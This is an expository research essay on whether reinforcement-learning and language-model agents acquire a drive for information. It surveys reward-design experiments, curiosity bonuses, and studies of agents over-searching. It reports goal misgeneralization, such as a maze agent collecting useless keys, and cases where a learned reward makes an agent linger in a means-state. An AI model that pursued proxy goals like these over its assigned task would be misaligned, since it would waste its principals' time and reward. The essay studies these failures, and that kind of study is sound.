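Evolution favours animals that leave surviving offspring, regardless of what they know. Yet people want to learn how a lottery turned out even when the answer can't help them. Part of the explanation may be that genes can't specify where a particular animal will find its food. They can only build an animal that learns, with likes and dislikes that steer its learning. The preferences that make the animal most successful need not be preferences for success itself.

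Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a computer experiment. They began with a learning agent, a range of simulated worlds and a score called fitness, such as the amount of food the agent eats in its lifetime. The agent doesn't learn from its fitness directly. It learns from a reward function, which gives a number to each situation. The experimenters tried thousands of reward functions, let agents live whole lives with each, and looked for the one that led to the highest average fitness:

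r* = arg max_r E[F(h)]

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from the reward function r in a randomly chosen world, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over worlds and lives. "Arg max" picks the r that makes average fitness largest. So there are two nested searches. The agent looks for behaviour that earns reward during its life, while the experimenters look across many lives for a reward function that produces high fitness.

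### Agents selected for eating that want something else

An agent can do better with a reward that also penalises thirst than with one based only on eating. In one simulated world, a grid of 36 squares had food in one corner and water in another. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Among 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04 points per step. With a much larger penalty, the agent drank so often that it had too little time to eat.

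In another simulated world, the best reward function produced behavior closer to curiosity. Two boxes stood in randomly chosen corners, and the agent had to open a box and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent less for opening a box (−0.01 points) than for doing anything else (−0.05). An agent with this reward kept opening the empty boxes, so when food appeared it had already learned where to go and what to do. An agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn this. Some other reward functions produced agents that opened boxes even more often but neglected to eat.

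Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), added an experiment in which the best reward favoured exploration directly. A simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps among three dead-end corridors. A worm lay hidden at the end of one, and each time the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The bird built a model of its world and planned with it, but the model took account only of what the bird could see at that moment. It therefore couldn't use the fact that the bird had just found a corridor empty. The experimenters searched over rewards of the form

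reward = β_F × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place.

With a reward for eating alone, the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms in its life. Its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, so the bird got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The experimenters selected rewards only by how much the bird ate, and the best one had β_F = 0.147 and β_c = 0.989. With that reward, the bird ate 408.7 worms. An action it hadn't tried for 100 steps earned about 0.98 points, more than six times as much as a worm.

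However, the experimenters included the term for neglected actions because they expected exploration to help. Their search shows that selection can favor a taste for novelty when it is among the options, but not that selection would produce one on its own.

### Why the agent's limits matter

Agents rewarded for fitness alone do worse only because they are limited, and one limit is the length of their lives. In the world with boxes, an agent rewarded only for eating would eventually find the best behaviour if its world stayed the same and it had enough time to learn. But it spends much of its short life learning what it would have learned earlier with a taste for opening boxes.

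Another limit is how far ahead the agent can plan. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied this in the corridor world, this time letting the bird see the worm. A bird that plans four steps ahead can't foresee any reward from a worm six steps away, so without a bonus it wanders at random. The bonus for neglected actions made it search systematically. This helped most at intermediate planning depths, where a bird with the bonus sometimes did as well as a bird without it that planned two steps further. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was always enough to reach the worm, the bonus gave no advantage.

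Sorg and colleagues also measured how well a taste for information substitutes for planning. When the worm was hidden, an ideal planner that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate 0.115 worms per step. The bird with the best bonus ate 0.075, about 65% as many, without working out where the worm could be. A bird that moved at random ate 0.006.

Selection doesn't always favour a taste for the unknown. In another of their worlds, the shortest route to food ran through a dark room where the bird couldn't tell its position. The best reward included a large penalty for places where the bird's predictions kept failing, and only a small bonus for rarely tried actions. With this reward, the bird took the long way round and ate 0.090 worms per step, close to the maximum possible. A bird rewarded only for eating kept entering the dark room and coming out on the same side, and it ate 0.014 worms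 per step. Selecting for food produced a taste for neglected actions in one world and a distaste for unpredictable places in this one, so we shouldn't expect it to produce a general love of information, since the useful taste depends on the agent's weaknesses and surroundings.

Both sides of the dispute about AI can cite these results. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a good enough planner would gain nothing from curiosity, which was true of the bird that planned eight steps ahead. But eight steps were enough only because the world had nine squares, and curiosity could still help as a shortcut on larger tasks.

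### Six kinds of curiosity compared

If a limited agent needs a taste of some kind, the next thing to ask is which one serves it best. Gruaz and colleagues compared six in 135 classes of computer-generated worlds, made of corridors and rooms. Some rooms were easy to fall into and hard to leave, some had exits to distant places, and in some the agent's actions had partly random results. The six rewards were for:

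- novelty, or reaching places the agent has rarely visited
- surprise, or seeing results the agent thought unlikely
- information gain, or changing the agent's model of the world
- empowerment, or having many actions with different, predictable results
- a mixture of surprise and variety in the agent's own actions
- reaching places that are hard to get to from elsewhere.

Agents that sought information gain were generally best at discovering every place and building an accurate model, while those that sought novelty were best at spreading their visits evenly. An equal mixture of the two came close to the best score on all three measures in almost every class of world. A mixture weighted towards information gain was also close to the best at finding a task reward, whether the reward was there from the start or appeared later, and whether the agent was told the reward's location or not.

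The two rewards complement each other because they fade differently. Information gain falls to zero once the agent has learned how its world works, and the agent then moves at random. Seeking novelty keeps the agent returning to places it has neglected, so it notices if something new appears there. Agents that sought surprise did badly in the long run because they spent much of their time in the random room. Agents that sought empowerment barely explored, since they couldn't predict what their actions would do in unknown places.

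The ranking also depended on the shape of the world. Novelty was among the best rewards for discovering places when most of the world lay along a single line, but among the worst when the world branched like a tree. So an animal's curiosity may suit one habitat well and another poorly.

These simulated agents had perfect memory and planned efficiently, unlike the birds in the corridors. This helps isolate the effect of each reward, but Gruaz and colleagues leave open how the results would change for agents with less memory or weaker planning.

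### Bonuses that designers add

Engineers have long given artificial agents a taste for exploration on purpose. The usual method, as Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, adds a bonus to the task reward:

total reward = task reward + η × bonus

The weight η sets how much the bonus counts, and designers can lower η as training goes on. One common bonus is the agent's error in predicting what it will see next. Another is 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken the same action in the same situation. This bonus is 1 the first time and 0.1 the tenth.

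In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari video games, with prediction error as the only reward. In one version of the method, the agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, although the score was not part of their reward. They also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen often enough to predict. The researchers suggest that the method worked partly because people design games to lead players towards new things.

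Burda and colleagues also tested the bonus in a nine-room maze with a single reward in the farthest room. Agents without the bonus never found the reward, while agents with it usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. This made learning far slower, though some agents still learned to reach the reward with enough training.

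An agent rewarded for prediction error is drawn to random noise because the error never goes away. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 every time. Suppose the error in a new room is 1 on the first visit and halves on each later one. By the fourth visit it is 0.125, so the agent gets twice as much reward from the screen as from the room, although it has nothing left to learn about the screen.

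*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats this bonus as a rough estimate of the value of information. Things that an agent can't predict are often worth investigating, and its prediction error normally falls as it learns about them. Watching the noisy television has no such value, but the error stays high, so the bonus overestimates the value for as long as the agent watches. A different bonus might not reward watching a screen that flips between a few fixed pictures, but still keep the agent watching an endless series of new ones.

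A natural remedy is to reward learning progress instead of error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and this remedy to Schmidhuber's work in 1991, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) is a recent attempt to refine it. The difficulty is that an agent has to estimate its progress from noisy experience. In tests reported in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), where some squares of a grid were random, an agent rewarded for each immediate drop in its error finished with an average error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. Chance drops in error on the random squares earned reward as if they were learning, so the agent kept returning to those squares.

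Even a bonus that rewards real novelty can distract an agent from its task if it never fades. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses based on information gain shrink to zero once the agent is certain enough about how its surroundings work. This would end the distraction after the agent has learned everything, but in a large world that could take a very long time.

Researchers now add similar bonuses when they train language models to reason. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists such bonuses among several ways to make a model try different lines of reasoning. *CDE* (2025) gives a model extra reward for responses that are surprising to it, but caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. *Count Counts* (2025) also limits its bonus, warning that too much of it can lead to aimless exploration. Both bonuses reward unusual reasoning rather than looking things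 up, so if a model kept a taste from this training, it would probably be for unusual answers more than for information.

### An agent that skips the most informative choice

An agent can miss important information even when it maximises its curiosity reward perfectly. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove this in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* with an imaginary machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then goes blank. If it plays, the display stays on, and each button press shows a digit that the agent controls and a random colour. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

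Inspection is the more informative choice. An agent that inspected can imitate the display by flipping coins, because it already knows how the display works. But an agent that skipped inspection can't get the answer about the alarm by waiting, because the alarm may still ring however long it has been silent.

Several standard curiosity rewards nevertheless favour playing. A reward for surprise favours it because the random colour brings one bit of surprise at every press, forever. A reward for rarely seen observations favours the lively display when the agent sums its rewards over 64 steps or more. A reward for empowerment favours it because the agent can keep changing the digit.

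A reward for information gain leads the agent to inspect, whether it counts rewards over a fixed number of steps or gives later ones less weight. If it instead adds up all its rewards over an infinite future without discounting them, inspecting and listening tie, although listening never settles the question in any finite time. An agent that listens forever also learns two bits in total on average, because a later alarm becomes less and less likely as the silence goes on.

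Rewarding changes in belief can also go wrong. Suppose an agent has to identify one of 16 equally likely possibilities, and its reward is the sum of the absolute changes in their probabilities. An option that reveals the answer at once earns 15/16 for the true possibility and another 15/16 for the rest, or 1.875 points. Another option halves the number of possibilities three times, leaving two. Each halving earns 1 point, for a total of 3. The agent therefore prefers the option that never identifies the answer. Rewarding information gain avoids this mistake, because the full answer provides 4 bits and the three halvings provide only 3.

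Viteri and colleagues studied agents that maximise each reward exactly, so the proofs don't show what a trained agent would learn to do. They also constructed a score that always rises when exploration strictly improves. But even with only two possible worlds, no algorithm can calculate such a score for every way of behaving, which is another reason to expect limited agents to rely on shortcuts.

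A taste for information is therefore a substitute for the harder calculation of what information is worth, but each version fails differently. An agent that likes surprise gets stuck on noise, one that likes novelty collects trivial variations, and one that likes changing its mind may prefer a drawn-out lesson. An agent that seeks information gain would inspect the alarm even if nothing depended on the answer.

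### How far training resembles evolution

The simulations by Singh and colleagues search for a reward function as well as for the behaviour that earns reward. In ordinary training on a task reward, the designers fix the reward, and training changes the network's behaviour directly. The network can therefore learn when to open a file, for example, without acquiring a general liking for opening files. Animals evolved likings because their genes couldn't specify each behaviour in advance, so their evolution is weak evidence that training on a task reward will produce likings in a network.

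The two processes are more alike when an agent has to find things out after its training ends. A language-model agent that starts work on an unfamiliar program is somewhat like a newborn in the world with boxes. Its network can store what nearly all programs have in common, but the agent must discover the details of this one, so a readiness to look around would help with almost every task. But here too, learned cues about when and where to look could be enough, without a built-in taste for information.

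Gradual adjustment can also produce a liking for information if the reward function can change. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that improves an agent's reward function in small steps during its life. Standard training leaves the reward function fixed, but developers do something similar by hand when they try several reward bonuses and keep the one that gives the best test scores. They could select a taste for novelty this way without caring whether their agent is curious.

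The limits that made curiosity useful in the simulations are also weaker for trained networks. A simulated bird starts each life ignorant, while developers can train a network on far more experience than any animal gets and then copy it, as Gwern points out. Limited planning, however, remains a problem on long tasks. If better planning later makes a taste for information unnecessary, training may be slow to remove that taste unless it greatly reduces the agent's reward.

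## Whether training on reward turns information from a means into an end

Designers who want an agent to explore often give it a bonus for novelty or surprise, but an agent can also learn to explore from the task reward alone. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.5 points at every play. A second machine has a 40% chance of paying 1 point at every play and a 60% chance of never paying anything. An agent with one play left should take the 0.5 points. An agent with 30 plays should try the second machine first, then stay if it pays and switch if it doesn't. This earns an average of 0.4 + 29 × 0.7 = 20.7 points, compared with 15 for never trying the second machine. Training that rewards only points will therefore favour agents that explore first, as long as they have enough plays left to use what they learn. It is less clear whether such an agent would keep exploring when it had nothing to gain.

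### Exploration from the task reward alone

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed three conditions for exploration to appear without a bonus for exploring. The agent's surroundings must stay the same long enough for early discoveries to be useful later. The agent must remember what it has found. And training must give an early action credit for reward that arrives much later.

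They tested this with meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many varied tasks so that it learns how to learn within each new one. Their agent was a small language model that read a record of its recent actions and rewards and estimated the value of each next action. In one task, it played three slot machines with unknown odds (a bandit problem). The odds stayed the same for about 30 episodes on average, then changed. In the other task, it crossed a grid with holes and earned 1/t points for reaching a goal in t steps.

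The scores below run from 0 for random play to 1 for an agent that already knows the best choice.

| Training condition | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions met | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Blocks of only one episode on average | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory cut from 1,024 tokens to 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Memory cut to 64 tokens | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| No credit for reward in later episodes | little change | 0.41 |

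With all three conditions met, the agent beat Thompson sampling on the slot machines (0.70 against 0.61). Thompson sampling is another name for the posterior sampling that Gwern recommends. On the grid, the agent wandered widely in the first episodes and later kept mostly to the paths that led to the nearest goal. In some trials it happened to find a goal early and stopped exploring.

After the third condition was removed, the agent had no incentive to learn anything for later episodes, yet it explored the slot machines about as well as before. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network's estimates varied with the details of a long record, almost as if it were drawing them at random from the range of plausible payoffs. Picking the highest estimate would then resemble Thompson sampling. They haven't proved this mechanism. On the grid, where estimates are harder to make, removing the condition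 lowered the score by more than a third. But if they are right, some exploration requires no interest in information, because the agent is only picking whatever looks best at that moment.

Rentschler and Roberts mainly judged exploration by the reward it led to. That measure suits their question, but an agent with a weak drive to gather useless information might have scored nearly as well. Their agent also learned from records of random play, so it never had to discover for itself that exploring was worthwhile.

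In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that explores with no external reward. It has a single target, such as a place in a maze, and learns which places tend to lead to which others. It heads for places that its network represents as similar to the target. After each failed trip, the network represents the places along the way as less similar to the target, so the agent tries somewhere else, and its search looks systematic. Once it reaches the target, the network represents the places on the successful route as more similar to it, so the agent repeats that route and stops searching.

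### Exploration from the chance to try again

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, start from the observation that exploring is pointless for an agent that gets only one try. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a policy by its average reward. Their objective, ReMax, scores it by the best of M tries:

score = E[max(μ(A₁), …, μ(A_M))]

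Here A₁ to A_M are actions drawn separately from the same policy, and μ(A) is the payoff of action A. E is the average over these draws and over the agent's uncertainty about the payoffs.

In one of their examples, exactly one of two machines pays a point, and there is a 75% chance that it is the right-hand one. With one try, the best policy is always to play the right-hand machine, which scores 0.75. With two tries, playing the same machine twice adds nothing. An agent that plays the right-hand machine with probability p scores

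0.75 × (1 − (1 − p)²) + 0.25 × (1 − p²)

The score peaks at about 0.81 when p = 0.75. With three tries, the best p falls to about 0.63. So being able to retry makes the agent vary its choices, even though the score has no term for novelty or information.

The agent doesn't use the result of its first try to choose the second, since the draws are independent. It varies its choices to avoid missing the winner, like someone who buys two lottery tickets with different numbers. A learning algorithm can later use the information this hedging produces, but that information is a by-product.

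Another example shows that ReMax ignores uncertainty that cannot affect the choice. One machine always gives 2 points. The other has an uncertain payoff that averages 1 point. If the second machine can never give more than 2 points, an agent with two tries never plays it. If it has a 10% chance of giving 10 points and otherwise gives nothing, the agent should play it about 31% of the time. An agent that wanted to know the payoff for its own sake would sometimes play the second machine even when it could never give more than 2 points.

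When the agent knows all the payoffs, the best policy is again to play the best machine every time. *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (Tong, Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) analysed how quickly exploration should fade as the agent learns. For machines with bell-curve payoffs and different averages, it proved that the total reward ReMax loses by not always playing the best machine eventually grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of plays. At that rate, going from a thousand plays to a million doubles the loss. With two tries, the long-run loss is as small as any good algorithm can make it.

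Nishimori and colleagues also trained neural networks with a version of ReMax. In Craftax, an open-ended game that keeps revealing new areas, these agents reached 11.9% of the maximum reward, compared with 9.3% for similar agents trained in the ordinary way without a bonus. But the researchers say that the behaviour in their larger experiments looked more like random variation than a deliberate search for information.

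Language-model agents also explore more if their training lets them retry. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues gave a small model up to three attempts at each training task (*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, 2025). After a failure, the model wrote a note about what had gone wrong and read it before trying again. Training credited each action for success on later attempts, weighted by 0.6 for the next attempt and 0.36 for the one after. Compared with ordinary training on the same number of attempts, this raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

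In Minesweeper, agents trained with the new method also varied their moves more than agents with ordinary training did. The original model already varied its moves, and the new method preserved more of that variety. So part of the difference arises because ordinary training made the model explore less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if training on reward always made models more curious.

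### How closely exploration follows its usefulness

An agent that explores only for reward should stop when exploring no longer improves its reward. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, tested this with two slot machines. One always paid 0. The other had an average payoff that varied between simulated lives and was typically −1 but sometimes positive. Trying the uncertain machine therefore usually lost a point per play, and was worthwhile only if the agent could recognise a good machine early enough to profit from it.

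They calculated the best number of trial plays as

n* = arg max_n { −n + E[(T − n) × μ × P(the machine looks good after n plays)] }

where T is the length of the agent's life and μ is the uncertain machine's true average payoff. The first term is the expected loss from n trial plays, and the second is the expected gain from the plays that remain. When life is short or the payoffs are very noisy, the best n is zero. The agents they trained on reward came close to these numbers, and in such conditions they learned never to try the uncertain machine. Near the point where exploring just becomes worthwhile, some of 1,000 separately trained networks explored and others never did. Chance differences at the start of training can therefore decide whether an agent explores at all.

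Lange and Sprekeler then trained agents on a grid with a small reward in a fixed place and larger rewards in places that changed between lives. Agents with short lives went straight to the small reward, while those with long lives searched for the larger ones. Some agents switched to the small reward when they had too little time left to reach a larger one. But agents did worse when their lives were a different length than in training. Training had evidently fixed part of their strategy, so an agent that learned to search in long lives may search too much in short ones, which would be closer to a habit than to a drive.

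*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with mathematically ideal agents on ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks. An ideal agent weighs evidence correctly and explores exactly as much as it needs to maximise its expected reward. The networks behaved almost identically to the ideal agents, and their memories tracked much the same quantities. This is the best evidence here that training on reward can make an agent treat information purely as a means. However, the paper compared behaviour on the slot machines only by total reward, so it would have missed a drive to gather information for its own sake unless that drive lowered the reward.

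Training on reward can teach an agent to avoid exploring when exploring would help. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, used a set of slot machines in which the first always paid more than the average machine but less than the best. At the start of training, an agent can't make good use of what it finds, so trying the other machines only lowers its reward. It learns to stay with the first machine and never gets the practice it needs to benefit from exploring. A standard training method earned 56 points, compared with 123 for Thompson sampling.

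Norman and Clune solved the problem by training one policy to explore and another to use the results, and together the two policies earned 128 points. The exploring policy does nothing but gather information, but training rewards it only when its record helps the other policy score higher. An agent can therefore spend all its time gathering information without having learned to value information for its own sake.

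These results are consistent with purely instrumental exploration, because the agents explored mostly when it could increase their reward and often learned not to when it couldn't. They don't rule out an intrinsic drive, since none of the experimenters tested whether a trained agent would give up reward for information it couldn't use.

### Keys that open nothing

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a clear example of an agent pursuing a means more than it needed to. The agent moved through a maze that contained keys and locked chests. It earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so the agent needed only half the keys, but it kept collecting extra ones.

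The agent made detours to collect all the keys, half of which were useless, before it opened the last chest, and this delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying, instead of opening the remaining chests.

The reward function was correct throughout. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because it came across keys more often than rewards, which made key collecting easier to learn. The task was to open chests, but the agent had no way to learn from the training levels that a key could be worthless.

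An agent that collects useless keys even when this wastes time may have a drive to collect them, or only a habit. The agent's network had no memory of earlier steps, and the agent had never encountered a level with more keys than chests. It may have kept following a rule such as "go to the nearest key" without representing the extra keys as useless. The language-model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) was also drawn off course by a key that opened nothing.

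Another experiment in the same study suggests how an agent can keep valuing a means when the reward is gone. In a game called CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. After training, the agent assigned a high value to being near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. Its value estimate had become tied to the place where it used to find the reward. An agent whose actions follow such an estimate can go on seeking a means that no longer leads to a reward. Here the agent's actions didn't follow the estimate exactly. When the experimenters made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it every time it got there, although its estimate was highest just before the wall.

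### How much correction an agent needs

Training on a few levels where pursuing the means doesn't serve the end can prevent the problem. In CoinRun, putting the coin in random places in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. The task with keys and chests required a larger share of such levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a similar experiment in which most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents with ordinary training kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of their training levels had a surplus of keys. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, putting it elsewhere in about 1% of levels was enough to teach the agent to go to the cheese instead of the dish.

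Ordinary training maximises average reward, so rare exceptions have little effect on what an agent learns. If collecting spare keys loses an agent at most 1 point per level, and only 1% of levels have spare keys, training could get within 0.01 points of the best possible average without correcting the mistake.

The alternative is to train the agent more often on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best achievable score. This worked very well when the researchers calculated that score exactly. Outside such simple games, a training method would usually have to estimate it, for instance from the highest score the agent has ever reached on that level. With this estimate, one of the more advanced versions of the method did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training. An agent rarely gets a high score by luck on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the agent's shortfall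 on those levels and didn't train it on them enough.

Although keys are not information, the research assistant described earlier could learn to collect documents the way the maze agent learned to collect keys, because it is trained on questions so hard that one more search nearly always helps. This may be one reason some language-model agents search when they already know enough. To correct the habit, developers would have to include tasks where further searching is useless and penalized. Nobody knows whether 1%, 10% or some other share of such tasks would be enough, since the thresholds differed even between simple mazes.

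### When the reward itself includes the means

In the experiment with keys, the agent learned the wrong lesson from a correct reward. A means can also become an end because the reward function treats it as one. Marklund and colleagues describe this as a conflation of reward and value. They write r for the true reward of each state and V* for its value, which is how much better or worse than average the future looks from there if the agent acts in the best way. A mistaken reward function r̂ conflates the two if

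c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V*

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The constants c and k only stretch or shift the scale, which doesn't affect what an agent prefers. The number β measures the mistake. At β = 0 the reward function would be correct, and at β = 1 it would reward every state purely for what it leads to.

In the three-state example described earlier, the agent waits in a common state, loses 1 point in an instrumental state and gains M points in a terminal state. Suppose M is 20 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step when it tries to. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting. The true reward per cycle is −1 + 20 = 19 points, or about 0.19 per step.

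Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 1 point in the instrumental state instead of −1. A full cycle then brings 1 + 20 = 21 points, or 21/102 ≈ 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state brings 1 point per step. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore stay there forever, where its true reward is −1 per step.

By the formula, a little conflation is enough to make the agent stay in the instrumental state, since any β above about 0.06 will do it. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental state has a value of about 18.6 and the terminal state about 19.8. With β = 0.1, the mistaken reward in the instrumental state is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 ≈ 0.96, almost the same as in the example. The instrumental state has a high value because it leads straight to the terminal state, but the agent gets that value only by moving on.

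Such a mistake can arise when a system learns its reward function from people's choices. A common method has people choose between short clips of behaviour and assumes that they judge only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips show single steps, and people judge each step by the true value of where it leads, this method learns the value function and treats it as the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the reward and value functions.

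They think the danger is greatest when the agent can rarely reach high-reward states but can easily return to states that have high value and little reward. Something like this happened in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Agents trained on a reward function learned from people's choices stayed on the top rung, because that function rewarded them for being close to the key.

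The paper is about learned reward functions in general and doesn't discuss information specifically, but its example can illustrate how an agent might come to overvalue research. Suppose people rate short excerpts of an assistant's work on a report and like those in which it has just found a relevant source. A reward function learned from these ratings may give credit for finding sources as well as for finishing the report. The assistant can finish the report only once, but it can nearly always find another source. If nothing limits its time or the number of sources it gets credit for, it would earn more reward by continuing to search.

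If training rewarded searching directly, an agent that kept searching might have acquired a real drive for information, or it might only want the approval that searching brings. Its behaviour in training would be the same either way.

### Which training favours which outcome

Training is most likely to keep information a means to an end when it rewards only finished work and often includes tasks where searching further is useless and lowers the agent's reward. The agent also needs to be able to recognise those tasks. Lange and Sprekeler's results suggest also varying how much time the agent has, so that it learns to adjust how much it searches instead of settling on one amount.

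Agents are more likely to seek information as an end, or at least out of persistent habit, when information is always scarce in training, when gathering it sacrifices little reward, or when the search itself is rewarded. Training with several attempts could reduce the reward an agent loses by exploring. In Jiang and colleagues' method, success on the second attempt earns 0.6 times the reward for success on the first, so an agent that uses its first attempt only to explore gives up a good deal of reward. If developers raised that factor close to 1, the agent would lose almost nothing by exploring first, and training would do little to discourage unnecessary exploration.

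The task reward alone doesn't determine whether a means becomes an end. Agents given the same reward for opening chests learned to collect either only the keys they needed or all the keys they could find, depending on the levels they trained on. The experiments make it plausible that ordinary training can produce agents that gather too much information. They give less reason to expect an intrinsic drive, since the agent that collected extra keys may have been following a routine, and no comparable experiment has yet shown an agent trained only on a task reward giving up some of that reward for information it knew to be useless.

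## What language-model agents do when information is useless, unexpected or unasked for

Unlike a starling, a language-model agent can state in plain English whether a search result was useful. This makes it easier to find out whether agents keep gathering information that they themselves judge useless. Many do, often until they run out of searches, and at first sight this looks like the drive that Steinhardt predicted.

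### How searching becomes the default

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded how this tendency forms. They gave a model a search tool and rewarded it only for correct answers. At first it sometimes answered from memory, but by step 50 of training it almost never did. Redundant searches, made after the model had already found enough evidence, rose to about half of all its searches. Meanwhile, the share of questions the model could answer without searching grew from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

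This is poor evidence of a drive. The reward didn't charge for searching, so the model gained nothing by learning to skip useless searches.

Tang and colleagues next tried a fixed penalty for every search. The model searched far less, but it also skipped searches it needed. Its accuracy fell, and training collapsed around step 250.

They then made the penalty depend on the question. During training, the model attempts each question several times with the search tool and several times without it. If it succeeds often enough without the tool, it loses α points for every search. If it succeeds only with the tool, it loses α points for each search beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. In that case, a correct attempt with five searches loses 3α points if the fewest used was two. The penalty applies only to correct answers, and only after the model has learned to use the tool.

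On one set of trivia questions, a model trained this way answered 74.0% correctly with an average of 0.56 searches per question, while a rival method averaged 2.04 searches for the same accuracy. Training can therefore remove much of the excess searching when it penalizes unnecessary searches, just as the maze agents stopped collecting useless keys once enough of their training levels had more keys than they needed.

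Finished models also over-search. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as how many eggs tigers lay. On average, having a search tool raised the models' accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate at which they declined the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. One model, o4-mini, stopped improving on the answerable questions after about 7 searches, though it could make up to 19. Setting it to reason harder nearly tripled the computation it used per correct response but raised its accuracy on those questions only from 74.1% to 74.6%.

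A model that looks up how many eggs tigers lay may well predict that it will find an answer, so its useless search isn't evidence of a drive to gather useless information.

### Searching on after five useless results

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that each required two facts. The agent had eight actions in which to search a small collection of paragraphs and answer. In some runs, the search tool was broken from the start and returned only unrelated paragraphs. After each result, the researchers copied the agent's conversation and asked in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The agent itself never saw this question, so it couldn't affect what the agent did next.

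The seven agents judged a broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Even after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions and kept searching on the rest until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 made five such judgments in a row on 284 questions. It answered only one of these on its own, but got 114 right when the researchers' software made it answer at that point.

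The agents might have kept searching because they expected the tool to recover. To check this, Zhang and colleagues also asked the agents to estimate their chances of success if they answered now and if they continued. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, estimated a higher chance of success from answering now at 595 decision points, but answered at only 32 of them.

It is harder to tell what does make an agent stop. If the tool fails from the start, the count of useless results rises with every step, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action would seem to be responding to five bad results. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two histories at the same step:

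Δ = P(answer now, if every result so far was useless) − P(answer now, if the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful)

P is a probability, and a result counts as useless if the agent judges it to be. Suppose each history contains four results. If the agent stops after a set time, it is equally likely to answer after either history, so Δ is zero. If it gives up after a long enough run of useless results, it is more likely to answer after the first history, so Δ is positive.

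For the four open models, Δ was between −0.02 and −0.11. A negative Δ can be sensible because an agent that has found something useful has more reason to answer. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each further useless result separately. In the smaller models, each one lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points. When the software enforced a rule of answering after five useless results, each one raised the chance by 15 to 17 points.

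### Why this looks more like habit than desire

An agent with a drive for information should lose interest in a source that never provides any, such as the blank change log. Most of these agents kept querying the broken tool whatever it returned, which is consistent with habit.

To test whether agents would switch away from a broken tool, Zhang and colleagues added a working backup that was slower and costlier. Two of the four open models switched after the first useless result. By their fourth action, the other two had switched for only 17% and 49% of questions.

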